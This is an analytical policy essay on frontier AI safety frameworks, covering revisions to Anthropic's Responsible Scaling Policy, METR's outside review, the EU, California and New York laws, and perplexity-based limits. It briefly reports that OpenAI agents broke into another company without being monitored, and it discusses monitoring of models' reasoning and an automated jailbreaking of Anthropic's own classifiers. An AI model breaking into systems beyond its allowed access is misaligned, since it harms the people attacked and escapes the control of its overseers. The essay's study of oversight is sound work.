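Requiring a developer to show that it has not crossed the threshold makes sense when a danger grows quickly, and it removes the incentive to run weak tests. But a developer can judge its own case too generously. For example, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

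It can also become impossible for any test to show that a model is below the threshold. Every new model then counts as over it, and the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another. The developer has to apply the safeguards to all its models or find a better measure. Anthropic did something like applying them to all models when it promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

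### Defaults, forecasts and outside reviewers

Written reasons are most useful when they explain a departure from a stated default. Anthropic must discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but the policy gives no default interpretation of an uncertain estimate, so readers have no fixed starting point to compare the explanation with. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the August report essentially conceded several of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

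Suppose the threshold counted as crossed by default whenever the 95 percent interval from a full year of data, including internal models, contained 2. METR's main estimate would have met that condition. Anthropic could still have disagreed, but it would have had to argue in writing, for instance, that the industry-wide figure of 1.4 was right or that the baseline period had been unusually slow. Outsiders could have re-examined that argument once more data were available.

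Developers can adopt a default without taking it seriously. They can choose one that will almost never apply, repeat the same excuse every quarter, or redact the figures behind their reasons. Döme and Sigmund found that European bank supervisors did not follow the default formula for the countercyclical capital buffer.

Expert panels can consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as what researchers do with the time AI saves them. They can also forecast the rate of progress that Anthropic "would expect" without significant AI contributions, which the acceleration condition uses as its baseline. Once AI is contributing, nobody can observe that rate, so nobody can check the forecast. If a developer expected 20 points a year instead of 15, progress would have to reach 40 points a year instead of 30 to count as a doubling.

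Panels should also forecast things they can check, such as the index's value in six months, and publish their forecasts before the results arrive. Experts have recently been wrong about this subject. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A record of such errors would help a panel decide how wide to make its ranges, and would make it harder for a company to fill the panel with people whose forecasts reliably favor the company.

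Even a good panel of indicators may not reveal a sharp acceleration in advance. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that such extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand. It found that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

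Outside reviewers can reduce that dependence. METR saw data on unreleased models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimate was higher than the one in the company's latest system card, and it publicly disagreed with the company about whether the threshold could plausibly have been crossed. A panel working only from published scores could not have done the same, because the most important models were not public.

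The reader still has to trust METR. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone worried about an acceleration, but redaction lets a company control which parts of an argument outsiders can check. METR was at least free to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it listed the types of evidence it could not discuss.

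Anthropic's policy has reasonable rules for choosing outside reviewers. They may have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve them. The rule for when a review must happen is weaker. Outside review is mandatory only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was below the threshold, it would not be required to undergo the review most likely to catch the mistake. The trust can still request a review, and Anthropic invited METR without being required to.

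METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

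## Who can change an indicator or a commitment, and what restrains them?

Anthropic replaced its AI research threshold in February 2026, reworded it in April and revised it again in July. No regulator or outside reviewer had to agree. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version and log the differences, but it doesn't have to do so before the day the change takes effect.

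The company that has to meet a commitment also decides what the commitment is. Some changes are necessary, since a developer that never revised its tests would soon be using bad ones. But outsiders need some way to tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient. Anthropic is a good case to study because it keeps old versions of its framework public and explains most of its changes.

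### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

| Version | In effect from | Main changes to thresholds and promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, a sixfold buffer, tests every three months, a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months, no fixed buffer, an automatic trigger softened, an AI research threshold added |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two, a weapons threshold added, a promise to define future tests early dropped |
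| 2.2 | May 2025 | Some insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause replaced with industry-wide recommendations, public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust gains power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reworded |
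| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised, fewer staff guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 2.0 reduced the board's control over tests. Anthropic decided that it was impractical for the board to approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. It dropped the prespecified tests and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This let staff fix a bad test quickly, but they could also replace a hard test with an easier one without a board vote.

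The same version turned a binding threshold into a warning level. Previously, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help automatically required stronger safeguards. From October 2024, this ability was only a "checkpoint", which prompts further tests and faster work on safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out the threat, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders can at least dispute this reasoning, because it concerns how dangerous the ability is.

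The longer testing interval is harder to judge. Avoiding rushed tests was a sensible aim, but the change also removed a deadline that the company had just missed. The company could have kept a shortened quarterly test and run the full set of tests twice a year.

A published change can go unnoticed. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025 as needlessly complex. The policy's changelog included the decision, but Anthropic left it out of its web page of updates, where it described version 2.1 as "minor updates". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the matter when Claude Opus 4 came out that May. Obsolete later added that a document linked from the page did discuss the change.

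Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard at a poor time, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft.

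A small change of wording can also greatly change which models a threshold covers. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert backing. Since May it has covered models that can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that was very useful to the team but could not replace the specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic also made the threshold easier to meet by lowering the harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. It said the new wording tracked the threat better. In October, its public list of safety goals still used the February wording.

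### The rewrite of February 2026

As late as version 2.2, Anthropic presented the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

The promise always allowed an exception, however. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI post by Williams and Freund, describes how that exception became broader. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

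In version 3.0, Anthropic moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that can help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep comprehensive records of AI development, test the model's behaviour and publish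 findings.

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on competitors. First, as described earlier, it will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can do so. Third, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and could be copied at similar cost, but will not necessarily delay.

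Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because Anthropic would have kept the strong safeguards under the old rule but does not adopt them under the new one.

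Anthropic expects that it will often lack strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and an 80 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). In the other 59 percent, the commitment to match them does not apply, even if all four have excellent safeguards.

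The *Risk Reports* are meant to compensate for some of this. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review changes to its safeguards since the previous report, so a description of a safeguard becomes a soft baseline that the company either keeps to or reports departing from.

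The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it too. This is a useful restraint because more people have to review the excuse that the company would be most tempted to use.

The July revision weakened another restraint, employee access to the unredacted reports. Anthropic had promised them to all employees with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200. It cited the need for secrecy in a growing company, and other cleared staff still get a lightly redacted version. But employees are among the few people who can compare the full text with the public one and object to omissions.

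### What became of the public goals?

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the company's targets. Under the company's policy, these are public goals, "not hard commitments", on which Anthropic will openly grade itself. Anthropic (2026) lists each change to the goals with its date, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording.

| Goal | First target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
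|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Report internally on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Estimate the cost of doing key work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
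| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
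| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open, new |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open, new |

The jailbreak goal shows how well a soft target can work. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its *classifiers*, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Its goal was to build a method that could do this at least as well as all of these people together. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. The comparison covered only biological weapons, and the goal also included chemical ones, but the result is still strong, and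 Anthropic had chosen the standard in advance.

The company changed the date for the extreme-security estimate ten days before the deadline because it wanted the same staff to work on company-wide security first. That may have been the right decision. In October, it declared the project broadly successful but acknowledged that it had not focused on the matching physical controls included in the original description.

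The goal for the constitution, the published document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, came closest to being missed. Anthropic kept the document current and tested models against it, but did less adversarial testing of its own safety arguments than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the document, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught. It retired the goal eighteen days after the target date. The policy says the Roadmap will cover alignment, along with security, safeguards and policy, but alignment has had no dated goal of its own since then. The plan to monitor AI development addresses some of the same issues.

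The Roadmap's fixed dates are a bigger weakness than any single missed goal. An if-then commitment requires safeguards to be in place before a dangerous model arrives, however soon that is, but a Roadmap goal is due on a calendar date, and nothing in the Roadmap makes it due earlier if progress speeds up. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as early as the beginning of 2027, but its largest security goal is not due until July of that year. METR, as described above, found it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed the research threshold.

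### Do public goals restrain anyone?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and earlier wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, argues that a public goal can force a company to act even without a penalty. His main example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and partners who sold the models had to run the same protections. Everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who got in the way met resistance. Embarrassment and performance reviews gave staff further reasons to meet the goal.

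Karnofsky thinks a promise works badly when nobody can keep it. Anthropic's old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next danger levels, which the company's leaders thought might happen within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. A finding that a model had reached those levels would therefore have badly hurt the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not reached them. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

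He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone. There may be a long period when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, even after a randomised trial. Competitors might treat a pause during such a period as an opportunity.

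In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides which arguments are good. He still sees value in some soft commitments, and considers the most important to be the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the trust can veto a big advance.

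Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first and became more positive. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also say Anthropic failed to correct people who took the promise as binding. But they never thought a pause was likely. They would rather Anthropic drop the promise and explain why than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and invoke the exit when necessary. Invoking the exit would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its models added.

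They would still have liked firmer promises that rivals could not undermine, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a requirement that the board approve any deployment of models above a set capability. They also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

In response to the worry that companies' reports could be empty, Karnofsky says that no policy text can force a company to write good ones. He expects outsiders to compare the reports and put pressure on whoever publishes the worst. This works only if enough outsiders read the reports and companies leave enough information in them to allow a comparison.

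Karnofsky and thezvi are partly talking about different things. Karnofsky's successes involve safeguards that Anthropic built, and a public goal does seem to help with those. thezvi's complaint is about models that Anthropic might release, and no entry in the Roadmap calls for holding a model back. Anthropic could meet every goal on time and still release a model that its own recommendations for the industry would rule out.

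The events of 2026 give some support to each side. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to be more honest about risk once a crossing no longer had drastic consequences. In August, under the softer policy, the company still did not believe it had crossed the research threshold, while METR thought it might have. Lighter consequences did not make Anthropic noticeably quicker to declare a crossing, though one disputed case with unclear evidence does not prove Karnofsky wrong. On the other hand, OpenAI paused some training that summer before its framework required it to. But it had just learned that its agents had broken into another company, which is a far stronger motive than a test score.

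### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Besides the conditions already described, OpenAI promised to "rigorously confirm" first that the risks have changed, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025).

OpenAI's clause is usefully narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exit clause because OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, which everyone can see, while Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so it cannot properly use the clause in secret.

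The requirements that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival and add little overall risk are weaker than they seem. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 60 percent and still be more protective. It could also argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so the change adds little risk. If the risk of a severe attack is 4 percent a year and five companies each add 0.2 percentage points on this reasoning, their small additions together raise the risk by a quarter. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met these conditions.

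In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of dangerous capability. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a related heading, "Harmful manipulation".

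The rewrite that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 will be a harder test. Constantin reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI has good evidence that it is out of date. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do.

OpenAI had not listed a new version of its framework by 9 November, so the old thresholds appear to remain in force. It applied them to Astra instead of waiting for easier ones. But it is rewriting the rules for Critical models while its first Critical model is on sale. When the new version appears, readers should check whether Astra would still be Critical under it.

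### Recalibration or convenience?

The date of a change is the easiest thing to check. If a company changes an indicator or commitment before anyone knows a model's results, it cannot have done so to excuse them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had forced it to stop, which counts in its favour. However, its leaders already expected models that might trigger a pause within about two years, so outsiders also need to know what a company expected when it made a change. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category after its models had been rated medium but, as far as its published ratings showed, before any had reached the level that required safeguards.

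A late change can be justified, because testers often discover that a measure is broken when they see strange results. But it needs better evidence, specifically about the measure. Finding that half the answers in the key were wrong is a reason to move a threshold, but being unable to meet a deadline is only a reason to report a miss. Anthropic's July revision of the research threshold meets this standard fairly well, because the old wording handled badly the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Its decision to move the security estimate to September does not, because the reason was a shortage of staff time. That is acceptable for a soft target, as long as nobody calls the change a recalibration.

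Companies can remove much of the doubt by reporting results against the old threshold for a while after changing it. If a developer raises a warning threshold from 60 to 75 after a model scores 63, and its next two models score 68 and 74, none of the three reaches the new threshold. If the developer reports both thresholds, readers can see that all three models would have triggered the old one, and can ask whether any of them turned out to be dangerous. When Google DeepMind recalibrated its CBRN alert in 2025, reporting Gemini 3 Pro's results against both the old and new thresholds would have shown whether the model or the recalibration had changed the outcome. Anthropic does this for its Roadmap by archiving old goals, which is why anyone can compare the original security project with the finished one.

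The direction of a series of changes is also evidence of whether they are honest corrections. If a company's first thresholds were as likely to be too strict as too loose, honest corrections should go both ways, and the chance that eight in a row would all make a threshold harder to cross would be 1 in 256. A company that deliberately started with strict thresholds would have an innocent explanation, but it should have announced that policy at the start.

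Anthropic's record is mixed. It has added thresholds, given the trust more power and, since July, promised to disclose every redaction. But the largest commitment it has dropped was a promise not to do certain things, and most of its additions since February 2026 concern what it must publish and who reviews it.

Approval is the weakest restraint at present. Anthropic's board has duties to the company as well as to the public, and Anthropic only has to consult the trust about a policy change, though it needs the trust's consent to choose outside reviewers. The policy sets no approval procedure for changing a Roadmap goal. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but a bad change would pass that review if the board had properly approved it. By contrast, a European bank that wants to relax its recovery indicators in a crisis must persuade its supervisor.

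Even without a supervisor, a company could adopt a rule that stricter thresholds take effect immediately and looser ones apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. It would then gain nothing from loosening a threshold to suit a model it had already built. It could still repeal the rule, but only openly and before it knew which model would benefit.

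## Can laws and shared standards make soft indicators binding?

A company that adopts a rule against loosening its own thresholds can later repeal it, unless a law prevents this. The European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York require the largest AI developers to write down how they use thresholds and to follow what they wrote. Each company still chooses its own measures and threshold values, because none of these laws sets a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The laws mostly add a penalty for ignoring the thresholds the company chose.

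### The European Union

A company can contest the presumption in Article 51 of the AI Act that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk class. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also add a model below the threshold to the class, and change the threshold.

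The number therefore determines who has to argue first. A developer that wasted much of its computation on a mediocre model would still have to notify the Commission, but poor test results might get the model out of the class.

The Act describes the duties for such models only in general terms, and a 2025 code of practice fills in the detail. Companies sign the code voluntarily. A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

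Signatories must name and justify *trigger points*, at which they run lighter evaluations such as automated tests. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. Depending on the results, the signatory must widen its assessment or carry out a full one. Several companies already use this kind of first check, but a signatory must also explain to a regulator why it placed the check where it did.

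The code also requires companies to define *systemic risk tiers* for the main dangers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capability, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the regulator can compare either with what happens.

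When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a *safety margin* for gains in capability after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out everything the model could do, and for safeguards that people get around. The first two correspond to g and e in the formula for a safety buffer. The code sets no minimum size, but some margins would still be hard to defend. For example, if a biology score of 70 is dangerous and scores rise by 4 points a month, a warning level of 65 covers about five weeks of progress and leaves nothing for the elicitation gap.

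A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Leaving this decision to the company was also a weakness of the Seoul pledge. But since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require mitigations, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

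The Commission does not approve thresholds in advance. A signatory that changes its framework has to log what it changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The law allows several tiers of threshold but does not set any. It does define the catastrophe that the thresholds should help prevent as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

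A soft indicator becomes binding when the law requires a company to "comply with" the framework that contains it. In the earlier example, a company promised harder tests and a report to senior management at a score of 60, and its model scored 63. If that promise is in the company's framework and the company skips the report, it breaks the law as well as its own policy, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the company runs the tests and writes the report, it has complied, even if it then decides to do nothing more.

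The company could also raise the threshold to 75. California requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The 30 days start when the change is made, so the model could be on sale before the justification appears.

The fine for one violation is small, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a developer that only just meets the revenue condition. The provisions that help people find out about a breach may be more useful. The law bars companies from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees in safety roles who report violations. A case would probably start with such an employee, because the attorney general has no staff inside the companies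 and no mandate to test models.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. Like California's law, it requires companies to publish a framework, comply with it and justify material changes. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

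If a law penalizes companies for breaking their own safety commitments, vague commitments are legally safer for them than specific ones. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and under a statute like California's, missing such a deadline could be a violation. It would be harder to show that a company had tested late if it had promised only to test "as appropriate." The EU code counters this by requiring measurable tiers, but the American laws have no equivalent. OpenAI keeps its thresholds in one document and its account of legal compliance in another, so a court might first have to decide which commitments the law covers.

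### What perplexity measures

Companies could avoid some of these problems if they all used the same measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

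log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.01. The log-perplexity is then 4.61/4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A better model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of about 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.2.

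OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when log-perplexity reached around 0.76.

This measure has advantages as a warning indicator. A developer can take it on the *base model*, the product of the first and largest stage of training, before anyone refines or releases the model. The score has no 100 percent ceiling. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computation does not. A METR employee, speaking personally, made that last point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

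### Why the scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another company's model predicts the same text equally well, giving the whole passage the same probability of 0.01, but splits it into eight tokens. Its log-perplexity is 4.61/8, or about 0.58, half the first model's. Under a limit of 0.7, this company would have to stop while the first one could continue.

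In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a comparison that ignores this difference would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI's own trend may have a related flaw. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this.

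Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion. On a 16-character passage, both models would score 0.29 per character. But companies would still need to test on the same text, and they can't all use OpenAI's private code. A model trained on more code would also do better on a code sample than an equally capable model trained on more prose. An independent body could keep a secret collection of mixed texts and test every company's base models on it, but it would need access that companies do not normally give. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the trend is an artefact of measurement.

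thezvi suggests starting with comparisons within one company's family of models. That would be enough to show whether a developer's progress was speeding up, though not enough for a common limit.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity does not measure how much a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. A reasoning model asked for 17 × 24 can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A perplexity test uses a fixed text with no room for this working, so the model has to put a probability on "408" immediately after reading "17 × 24 =". According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges this omission and calls the increase in capabilities from reasoning drastic.

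According to thezvi, perplexity differed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning, so a warning threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Perplexity began to fall substantially again with GPT-5.3.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity, which is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.6, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would have eliminated more than a third of its avoidable error. If the floor were 0.3, the same improvement would have eliminated about an eighth. According to Mint, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, thresholds spaced equally in log-perplexity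 would be poorly suited to a safety standard.

A binding limit on perplexity would also make it a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, because developers close to the limit could put their effort into reasoning and later training, which perplexity does not measure. Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which would help if those covered reasoning.

### A limit without a number

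In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is close to a perplexity of 2, which means predicting each token is about as uncertain as a fair coin toss. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to test their safety cases before anyone uses the models.

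This range resembles a warning level because reaching it would call for extra work without determining the decision. However, it is not based on a threat model. The developer starts with a score and later finds out which abilities come with it.

The limit itself would be firmer, because developers would commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone, such as a successor to current systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

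Eight days later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI will keep publishing its perplexity scores, the one part of the plan it can carry out alone.

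The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. That is reasonable, since a permanent limit might outlast the danger, but someone has to decide when conditions have improved enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the statement does not identify a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any consequence for a breach. OpenAI also expects that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Because so much is left open, a company could sign up today without changing its plans.

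### Anthropic's waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on the same day. It outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier.

The last of these would create a hard limit by letting regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation and wants a qualified agency to choose the thresholds, but proposes no values himself. An earlier legislative proposal from Anthropic used computation of 10^25 operations, along with revenue or research spending, to decide which developers the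 rules should cover. According to The Decoder, the company wanted to eventually replace raw computation with capability, because dangerous models would probably need less computation over time.

For self-improvement, Amodei proposes requiring a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. He does not set a score at which a model counts as much more capable, but once a model counts, the wait does not depend on anyone's estimate of how fast AI research is going.

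A waiting period has an advantage over most of the other devices because it slows research most when the new model is a large improvement. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 120 days and continues using the old one during the wait. If the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait reduces the work done in the interval by about 2 percent, and a 90-day wait reduces it by about 12 percent. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the reductions are about 8 and 50 percent.

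Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version on a trial basis. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time. The company also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has not tied the end of the delay to a published score or range, so it will have to judge its own readiness.

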